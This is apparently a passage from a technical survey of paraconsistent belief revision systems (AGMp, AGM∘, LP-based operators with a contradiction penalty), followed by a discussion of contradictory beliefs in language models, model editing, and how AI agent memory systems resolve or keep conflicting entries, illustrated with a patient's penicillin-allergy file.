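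The first of their two systems, AGMp, keeps AGM's remainders and selection functions but uses ¬ in the postulates. Revision by p removes ¬p and then adds p, as in the Levi identity. A doctor who believes ¬p and learns p therefore stops believing ¬p instead of believing both, so revision differs from addition, as it does in FDE. Tanaka's collapse result for da Costa's logics doesn't apply here because it concerned the particular spheres Tanaka used.

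If the reasoner uses ∼ in the Levi identity instead, revision removes only the strong denial ∼p, and ¬p may stay. The same logic therefore allows two kinds of revision, one that always removes a conflict about the input and one that can leave it in place, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

AGMp changes two of the AGM postulates. Two equivalent sentences can have negations that aren't equivalent, so Extensionality now applies only if the negations are equivalent too. AGMp also replaces Recovery with Relevance, which lets a reasoner who removes p give up q only if some part of the old beliefs, including everything the reasoner kept, doesn't imply p alone but does with q added. In these logics Relevance is equivalent to Recovery given the other postulates, although it sounds much more reasonable, so the problem about Cleopatra's children returns.

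### External revision on belief sets

External revision, which adds the new belief before removing its negation, had been possible only for belief bases. Priest suggested in 2001 that it could work for belief sets in a paraconsistent logic. Testa and colleagues worked out the details.

To check whether the second step could also remove the input p, let M be a largest part of the enlarged belief set that doesn't imply ¬p, and suppose M does not contain p.

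1. M is as large as possible, so M and p together imply ¬p.
2. M and ¬p together also imply ¬p.
3. Since "p or ¬p" is a logical truth, M alone must imply ¬p, which contradicts the choice of M.

So every such M contains p, and the input always survives.

The outcome of external revision depends only on the input and on what the reasoner would believe after simply adding it. Suppose one doctor believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A second doctor has the same beliefs but has also accepted a negative allergy test without resolving the conflict. If both revise by the test result, external revision gives them the same beliefs. Internal revision might not, because it starts from two different belief sets.

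Testa and colleagues prove representation theorems for contraction and for both kinds of revision. Under these theorems, an operation meets the basic postulates if and only if some selection function produces it. The theorems do not cover the supplementary postulates.

The basic postulates also do little to protect unrelated beliefs. Testa and colleagues extend consolidation, which removes all contradictions, from bases to belief sets. On the patient's base, consolidation always kept e, the belief that the patient is due for a vaccine. But the belief set also contains "if the patient is due for a vaccine, the patient is both allergic and not allergic", because it contains a and ¬a. One of its largest consistent parts keeps this conditional and drops e. A selection function may choose that part, and the doctor would then stop believing that the vaccine is due.

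### Protected beliefs

In their second system, AGM∘, marking a sentence as consistent also protects it. If the reasoner believes ∘p, trying to remove p has no effect, just as if p were a logical truth. Someone who believes both p and ∘p boldly accepts p, and someone who believes ¬p and ∘p boldly rejects it.

This suits a rule that nobody on a ward may override, but it is risky for ordinary facts. Suppose a doctor boldly accepts that a patient is allergic to penicillin (a), and an allergy test then comes back negative. Revision can't remove a but still adds ¬a, which makes the doctor's beliefs trivial. To avoid this, the doctor must stop believing ∘a before accepting the test result.

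In *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024) examine when ∘a can be withdrawn. In a logic they call RCie, ∘∘a is a logical truth, so ∘a is protected and the doctor can never withdraw it. In the weaker logic RCbr, ∘∘a is not a logical truth. They prove this with an infinite model built from the integers and their remainders on division by primes. RCbr is therefore the better choice for a clinic that might later need to withdraw ∘a.

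Their main aim is to base AGM∘ on epistemic entrenchment, the ordering of beliefs by how reluctant one is to give them up. Equivalent sentences should have the same place in that ordering. In most logics of formal inconsistency, though, we can't always replace a sentence by an equivalent one after ¬ or ∘. RCbr fixes this by adding the rule that if two sentences are provably equivalent, their negations are too.

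In one of their examples, an anti-doping agency believes that its test is reliable (R), that an athlete's result is positive, and that a positive result from a reliable test shows a violation. Then it learns that the athlete took a contaminated supplement that makes the test unreliable in this case (¬R). The agency first adds this news, so it believes both R and ¬R, and then removes the contradiction by giving up whichever is less entrenched. If it trusts the report about the supplement, it gives up R.

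Coniglio and colleagues infer that the agency can then no longer conclude that there was a violation. But the belief that there was a violation is already in the agency's belief set, and losing its original support is not enough to remove it. Under the entrenchment rule, the agency gives up this belief only if it is no surer of "the test is reliable or there was a violation" than of "the test is reliable". With a belief base, the agency would have given it up automatically.

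The conditions on the ordering also conflict as stated. The first puts every sentence p for which the reasoner believes ∘p at the top, and the second puts every sentence the reasoner doesn't believe at the bottom. In RCbr, ∘a and ∘¬a are equivalent. If a doctor boldly accepts a, the first condition puts ¬a at the top because the doctor believes ∘¬a, and the second puts it at the bottom because the doctor doesn't believe ¬a. Presumably the first condition should apply only to sentences the reasoner also believes.

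### Redefining addition

*On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2022) starts from Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates, which represents all of a reasoner's beliefs as one formula. If that formula is consistent with the input, revision must simply join the two with "and". In LP, every formula is designated when all the letters have the value B, so any two formulas count as consistent, and revision under these postulates is always addition.

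Weakening this postulate doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that learning a logical truth changes nothing, and keep the two supplementary postulates.

1. In LP, the supplementary postulates say that revising by "p and q" is the same as revising by p and then adding q.
2. Let p be a logical truth. Then "p and q" is equivalent to q, so revising by q is the same as revising by p and then adding q.
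3. Revising by p changes nothing, so revising by q is the same as adding q.

Schwind and colleagues respond by redefining addition. In LP, a model of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula designated. Changing a letter from T or F to B never stops an assignment from being a model. So p∧q has four models, but three of them are models only because the assignment with both letters T is a model. Schwind and colleagues give special status to the least contradictory models, those in which changing any B to T or F would stop the assignment from being a model.

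Their new expansion takes the least contradictory models of the old beliefs and keeps those in which the input is designated. If none remain, the expansion is inconclusive, and the reasoner has to look at other assignments. This happens when someone who believes p∧q learns ¬q, because ¬q is F in the only least contradictory model. Ordinary addition in LP would give q the value B.

When the postulates use this expansion, revision no longer collapses. Schwind and colleagues proved that an operation satisfies the new postulates if and only if it comes from a suitable ranking of all three-valued worlds for each belief formula. The lowest-ranked worlds are exactly the least contradictory models of the old beliefs. The new beliefs are whatever is designated in all the worlds that rank lowest among those where the input is designated. Unlike the theorems for AGMp, this one also covers the supplementary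 postulates.

They also propose an optional postulate to stop contradictions from spreading. If no least contradictory model of the beliefs or of the input gives certain letters the value B, then no least contradictory model of the result may do so.

### The price of a contradiction

Like AGM's postulates, the new ones do not specify the ranking. Schwind and colleagues supply one by adapting Dalal's operator, which counts changed letters. Changing a letter from T to F or from F to T adds 1 to the total. Changing it from T or F to B adds a penalty for contradiction that the user chooses.

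Suppose a reasoner believes p∧¬p∧q∧r and learns ¬q. A classical AGM operator would also settle the conflict about p, which the input doesn't concern. In LP, the old beliefs have a single least contradictory model, in which p = B, q = T and r = T. Changing q to F carries a penalty of 1, and changing it to B carries the penalty for a contradiction. If the penalty for a contradiction is 1 or more, the result is p∧¬p∧¬q∧r, which corrects q and keeps the contradiction about p. If it is below 1, q becomes contradictory as well.

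A larger example has twelve letters, all of which the reasoner believes to be false. The input allows four options, along with more contradictory versions of them.

| Option | Letters changed to T | Letters changed to B | Cost at price 1 | Cost at price 2 | Cost at price 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

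When the penalty for a contradiction is 1, the first three options tie for the lowest total. Between 1 and 2, option 3 has the lowest total, and at 2 it ties with option 4. Above 2, option 4 has the lowest total, so the reasoner accepts seven outright changes of mind to avoid any contradiction.

When the weight of a contradiction is below 1, making a letter contradictory always counts for less than changing it outright. In options 2 and 3, the letters that changed to T now become B instead, and the resulting versions tie with option 1 at five contradictory letters each. Every weight below 1 defines the same operator, which never gives up an old belief. It is not quite addition, because addition would also allow the version of option 4 with seven contradictory letters.

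All penalties for a new contradiction that exceed the number of letters also define the same operator, because one new contradiction then counts for more than changing every letter outright. If no least contradictory model of the beliefs assigns B to any letter, and the input is classically consistent, this operator's result is free of contradictions.

### How far the operators agree with classical revision

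For every classical operator that meets the Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates, some LP operator gives classically equivalent results on consistent beliefs, whatever the input. But this holds only if we first rewrite the beliefs as a list of the classical worlds where they are true, joined with "or". For Dalal's operator, a penalty greater than the number of propositional letters is enough.

The rewriting makes no difference to the classical operator, but it can make a large difference in LP. Schwind and colleagues compare p∧q with p∧(¬p∨q), which are equivalent in classical logic. In the patient's file, the first could mean "over 65 and due for a vaccine" (d∧e), and the second "over 65, and if over 65, due for a vaccine" (d∧(¬d∨e)). The first has only one least contradictory model, in which d and e are both T. The second has another, in which d is B and e is F.

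Suppose the doctor learns that the vaccine is not due (¬e). With the first formula, the doctor can conclude that the patient is over 65 and not due for it. With the second, ¬e is already designated in one of the least contradictory models, so the postulates require the doctor to keep that model and believe d, ¬d and ¬e. The result is contradictory however heavily contradictions are penalized, even though the original beliefs and the input were both consistent.

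The second formula also gives a poor answer when the birth certificate arrives. The same model makes ¬d designated, so the doctor again has to believe d, ¬d and ¬e. But ¬e would not follow even from ordinary addition in LP, since neither the rule nor the certificate implies that people under 65 aren't due for a vaccine. Rewriting the beliefs first avoids the contradiction, but the result no longer distinguishes the rule from the facts, and with n letters it may have to list up to 2ⁿ worlds.

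One can also keep all eight of AGM's postulates in LP by changing what counts as a conflict, so that the reasoner gives up a belief only if combining it with the input would make the belief set trivial. This never happens with ordinary LP sentences, so revision is again the same as addition. Revision can differ from addition in algebraic models, where beliefs are elements of a lattice and some elements have nothing in common with their negations. A reasoner who learns the negation of such an element must give the element up, as in classical revision. For other elements, at least one permitted outcome keeps both the element and its negation.

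### When does an old contradiction go away?

All three systems can now add the phone number to the patient's full file and keep both claims about penicillin, because the number doesn't conflict with anything the doctor believes.

If a doctor believes both a and ¬a, and a reliable allergy test then comes back negative, neither system based on LP changes the doctor's beliefs. The letter a already has the value B in every world that matters, so ¬a is already designated in all of them. Raising the penalty for contradictions doesn't help, because it applies only to new ones, and leaving a letter at B incurs no penalty. Schwind and colleagues want reasoners to be able to tolerate a contradiction until they get information that resolves it, but under their postulates a plain report of ¬a can't resolve it.

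AGMp removes a if the underlying logic treats a sentence and its double negation as equivalent. But it would also remove a if the second clinic merely repeated its old entry, and the doctor would have to drop ¬a if the first clinic repeated its own entry instead. Any new report about penicillin therefore resolves the conflict in favour of the clinic that made it.

| System | When the reasoner gives up a belief | Negative test, entries 1, 3 and 4 only | Negative test, full file |
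|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked three-valued worlds | the belief fails in a most plausible world where the input is designated | depends on the ranking | a and ¬a both stay |
| AGMp | the beliefs imply the negation of the input | ¬a replaces a | ¬a stays, a goes |
| LP with a price | no least contradictory model of the beliefs makes the input designated, and the price is at least 1 | ¬a replaces a | a and ¬a both stay |

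Priest wanted the reasoner's response to depend on the evidence, but none of these systems does that, because none represents how strong the evidence for an input is. Somebody has to decide whether a report is good enough to settle a dispute. A clinic using AGMp could then revise by the reports that are good enough and add the rest without revising.

### The cost of computing a revision

Neither Girard and Tanaka nor Schwind and colleagues analyse how hard their operations are to compute, but we can work out an upper bound for the operators with a price.

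1. To check that an assignment is a least contradictory model of the beliefs, change each B in turn to T and to F, and see whether the beliefs are still designated. This is quick.
2. Deciding whether some world makes the input designated within a given cost of such a model is therefore in NP, because one can propose the world and the model and check both quickly.
3. With n letters there are at most (n+1)² possible costs, so the search used for Dalal's operator finds the lowest one in a number of tests proportional to log n.
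4. One more test determines whether a given conclusion is designated in all the cheapest worlds.

This matches the bound for Dalal's operator, so allowing contradictions doesn't move the problem into a higher class.

The amount of computation that AGMp and AGM∘ require depends on the selection function, which the theory does not specify. Their underlying logics contain classical logic, so even checking whether a belief set contains a given sentence is at least as hard as checking classical consequence. Testa and colleagues regard the three-valued logics among these as the best candidates for implementation in a program.

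A program can easily reorder worlds if it already has a list of them, but the number of three-valued worlds triples with each added propositional letter, from 81 for four letters to more than 200 trillion for thirty.

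## Contradictory beliefs in language models and in the memories of AI agents

The methods described so far start from a written list of sentences. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, has no such list. Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, none of which represents a particular sentence, so researchers have had to decide what counts as one of the model's beliefs.

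*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines belief by behaviour. A model believes something if it consistently gives that answer, in whatever wording, when asked directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) instead looks for patterns inside the model and judges them partly by how coherent they are. Coherence comes in degrees, so a model could have beliefs on this account even if some of them conflict.

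Language models often make contradictory judgments. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) asked six models to verify proposed answers to factual questions and, separately, to refute them. About 30 per cent of the time, a model did both for the same answer. Some of this may be suggestibility, since asking a model for a refutation encourages it to produce one. In one version of the test, the rate averaged 59 per cent for OpenAI's models and 20 per cent for Anthropic's.

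These models still don't assert everything, because they compute each answer from their weights and the text they are given, rather than deriving every logical consequence of a set of sentences. Contradictory answers about penicillin therefore don't lead a model to conclude that the patient is nine years old. For the same reason, a model's beliefs aren't closed under consequence, so it may accept two premises and still get the conclusion wrong.

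Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, describe two difficulties with holding models to rational norms of coherence. The first is that their training text is incoherent. This explains the models' contradictions but doesn't excuse them, since a doctor with a contradictory file still has to reason well. The second, more serious difficulty is that the probabilities a model assigns to the next piece of text don't measure how strongly it believes a statement. Without such a measure, we can't apply a probability threshold for belief like Shear and Fitelson's.

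### Editing a single belief

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat this as belief revision and list twelve open problems, several of which AGM faces too. If the new fact is that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it doesn't determine whether both are American or both are Canadian. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source, so the model has no basis for accepting or rejecting it.

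Hase and colleagues invented a world in which some facts make others likely, so that their test would have definite right answers. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about this world. They then edited the model and compared its answers on 5,000 test cases with those of an ideal reasoner who updates by the rules of probability.

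The table covers the edits that should also have changed a second belief about the same person or thing.

| Question | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact as the edited one, about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The same kind of fact as the dependent one, about another subject | 98% | 98% |

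The correction left almost all unrelated beliefs unchanged, but it hardly ever changed the belief that depended on it. In one case, the model learned that a woman had studied at a different university but didn't update her probable occupation. It didn't even accept the new sentence when "is true" was added to the end.

The model was tiny, and before editing began, it hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

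### Withdrawing a reason

People usually correct a model by telling it something during a conversation, which doesn't change its weights. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when someone withdraws a reason for an answer. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. If candidate B has both priority and the highest score, and the user then withdraws B's priority, the right choice is still B.

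Doyle's truth maintenance system handles this because it keeps a belief that has lost one of its two justifications. The ten models that Park and colleagues tested often dropped the answer along with the reason. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a short explanation before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
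|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Keeping track of a story (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because every model answered correctly before the withdrawal. In the other tasks, some of the later errors were probably there from the start. In their explanations, some models seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as ruled out.

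Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped little. In a follow-up with five of them, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Further training on a task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other tasks.

Hase's edited model changed too little and these ten models changed too much, so neither result supports a general claim about how readily language models revise their beliefs. The ten models have between 4 and 32 billion weights, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

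### A memory that revises on arrival

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, often with a store of notes outside the model. Because the notes are explicit entries, the theory of belief bases applies to them more directly than to the model's weights. According to *MoM* (2026), the designer of such a memory has to decide whether to settle a fact's current value when new information arrives or when someone asks for it, and what to do with the rejected value. If the system overwrites the old value, it can't recover from a wrong decision.

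Kumiho, a commercial memory system, resolves conflicts when new information arrives, such as when a client recorded as preferring warm colours asks for cool ones. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, its developer, Young Bin Park (2026), argues that it satisfies AGM's basic postulates for revision, restated for belief bases.

1. The system creates a new version of the entry "colour preference", containing "cool tones".
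2. It records that this version supersedes the old one.
3. It moves the tag "current" from the old version to the new one.

The agent's beliefs are whatever the tagged versions contain. The old version stays in the records, so an operator can inspect or restore it.

The proofs of Consistency and Vacuity are hard to reconcile. For Consistency, Young Bin Park treats each stored value as a separate atomic sentence. Distinct atomic sentences can't contradict each other, so the memory is always consistent. But then "warm tones" and "cool tones" don't contradict each other either, so Vacuity requires the system to keep both. Kumiho sensibly drops "warm tones", which violates Vacuity as stated. The two preferences would conflict if each entry could have only one current value, but the logic used in the proofs has no such rule.

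The argument that Kumiho satisfies Relevance also fails. This postulate lets a reasoner remove a belief only if it helps to imply the one being given up. Suppose a clinic stores "allergic to penicillin" and "asthmatic" in the same version of an entry. To remove "allergic to penicillin", Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, which removes "asthmatic" too. According to the proof itself, putting back a belief like "asthmatic" doesn't restore the one that was given up. A clinic can avoid the problem by storing one belief per entry, which Kumiho allows.

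Kumiho can also record that one belief depends on another. If the client's colour palette depends on the preference for warm tones, the system can flag the palette for review when the preference changes, but the agent has to decide whether to revise it. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) requires this kind of re-evaluation for a memory to count as correct.

Kumiho passed all 49 of its developer's tests of the postulates. This is evidence that the program follows its specification, but it doesn't correct the flaws in the proofs. The guarantees also apply only after a language model has turned a conversation into entries. If the model files "prefers cool tones" under a new name, the old preference stays current and the memory detects no conflict.

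A model can also fail when it reads the memory. On LoCoMo-Plus, a test with 401 questions about long conversations, Kumiho retrieved the right memory 395 times, but only 93.3 per cent of the final answers were correct. The model had the right memory for about 21 of the roughly 27 wrong answers. When the test's creators repeated the experiment, accuracy was in the mid-80s. *Operative Contexts* also distinguishes what a memory stores from the information that guides an agent.

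Other systems also check new information when it arrives, but handle conflicts differently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting any update that contradicts a set of core facts, much like Makinson's 1997 version of revision with a protected core. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the status of each claim, including whether it is contested, and uses a language model only when simpler checks can't settle a conflict. On a test built from conflicting claims, the system was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best method that only combined several answers.

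### What counts as a conflict?

Wang (2026) gives an example in *TOKI* that is similar to the patient's file. One entry lists Alice's medication as penicillin, and a later entry lists it as amoxicillin. TOKI treats two entries as contradictory if they give different values for the same property of the same subject at the same time. It can then keep the later entry, keep the one with higher confidence, wait for a clinician, or apply a written policy. It stores the rejected entry in an audit record.

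But a patient can take two drugs, and amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so these entries may not conflict at all. TOKI's definition also misses the danger in "allergic to penicillin" and "takes amoxicillin", because the two entries concern different properties. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against resolving every apparent conflict by keeping the newest entry. A new entry may report a change, correct a mistake, or hold only in a different context.

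Wang's main theorem concerns systems in which a language model picks the winner among contradictory beliefs and may choose differently if the same case is run again. Wang proves that, in a standard model of database operations, such a system can guarantee the same outcome only if it logs each verdict together with the inputs that produced it. None of the deployed systems that Wang examined did this. Being able to repeat a decision is useful in an investigation, but it doesn't show that the decision was good.

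In BeliefShift, a benchmark that Wang cites, models from seven families left up to 42 per cent of the contradictions between separate conversations unresolved.

### A memory that keeps the conflict

*StateFuse* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a permanent history of claims, evidence and retractions. A program that reads the memory gets any conflicting claims together. Both clinics' entries about penicillin would stay in the patient's file, much as they would in a database that computes consistent answers from its repairs.

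On a benchmark's conflict tasks, StateFuse was no more accurate than the other memories tested. The benchmark usually counts the latest fact as correct, so a system that always uses the newest entry scores well. But StateFuse showed the contradiction in every one of these tasks, as did simpler stores that keep several values for a fact. Raw logs and stores that keep one value showed none of them. For a doctor about to prescribe penicillin, seeing the contradiction matters more than the tied scores.

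The agent still needs a way to answer questions. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) ranks conflicting memories when a question comes in. It prefers a team's shared memories to an individual's, then valid memories to outdated ones, and then the most recently maintained. If the two clinics' notes are of the same type and both count as valid, the answer about penicillin depends on which note the system updated last. This is as arbitrary as it was for the Darwiche–Pearl doctor, but the system keeps the other note, so someone can still check it.

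A better ranking would use the strength of the evidence, which the paraconsistent revision systems in the previous section didn't represent. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a memory that stores probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. The memory did no better than trusting the latest entry on a common benchmark, because the benchmark contains few contradictions from unreliable sources. It did better on a test with more contradictions and outdated facts, once it had an estimate of how reliable each observation was. However, the estimates came from how confidently people expressed themselves, which can mislead when, for example, a clinic confidently records a mistake.

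Keeping both entries also doesn't help if the agent reads only one, a weakness this approach shares with local change. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) studies groups of agents that each read some of the documents. The agents have to retrieve and report both conflicting claims before any model can compare them.

Ranking can't resolve every conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that their memories don't contain enough information to resolve. The agents were weakest at asking for clarification, which is the right response to the penicillin dispute.

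### A paraconsistent logic that consults a language model

Allen and colleagues built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its information from a language model instead of from people. Whenever their reasoner has to evaluate an atomic sentence, it queries the model on whether the model can verify the sentence and whether the model can refute it. The reasoner uses the answers in a paraconsistent logic called analytic containment.

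Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete when the model is consulted: its rules derive every inference that is valid in the logic and no others.

1. The reasoner stores the model's first answer about each sentence and reuses it, so the sentence's value never changes during the reasoning.
2. The stored values therefore form an ordinary interpretation of the logic, and any inference that is valid in all interpretations is valid in this one.
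3. Any ordinary interpretation could also have come from some set of stored answers. The valid inferences are therefore the same as before, and the existing rules still capture them.

The proof doesn't assume that the answers are true. A model that answered at random would satisfy the theorem just as well.

Allen and colleagues also tested the quality of the models' verdicts on 800 question-and-answer pairs. They accepted a verdict only if the model verified an answer and didn't refute it, or refuted it and didn't verify it. This raised the average accuracy score (macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1) by about 0.06 compared with asking a single true-or-false question, but the models gave a usable verdict on only 50 to 59 per cent of the pairs.

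The reasoner also ran on a medication database with 28 rules and 200 facts. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, aren't addictive. The reasoner inferred 712 further statements and found 92 contradictions, most of them between a conclusion drawn from a false rule and the language model's answer. Eleven concerned beta-blockers, which were safe for people with asthma according to a false rule. The other conclusions remained usable, as the logic guarantees. The run took just under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

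The reasoner finds these contradictions but doesn't resolve them. Allen and colleagues regard a contradiction in the model's answers as a legitimate state to record, whereas Testa and Coniglio's systems are meant to remove it. The reasoner can clear a stored answer and ask the model again, but Allen and colleagues leave open how it should revise its beliefs. They mention truth maintenance as one option. If a pharmacist deleted the false rule about beta-blockers, a system that had recorded the justification for each conclusion could withdraw the eleven that depended on the rule and leave the rest of the database unchanged.
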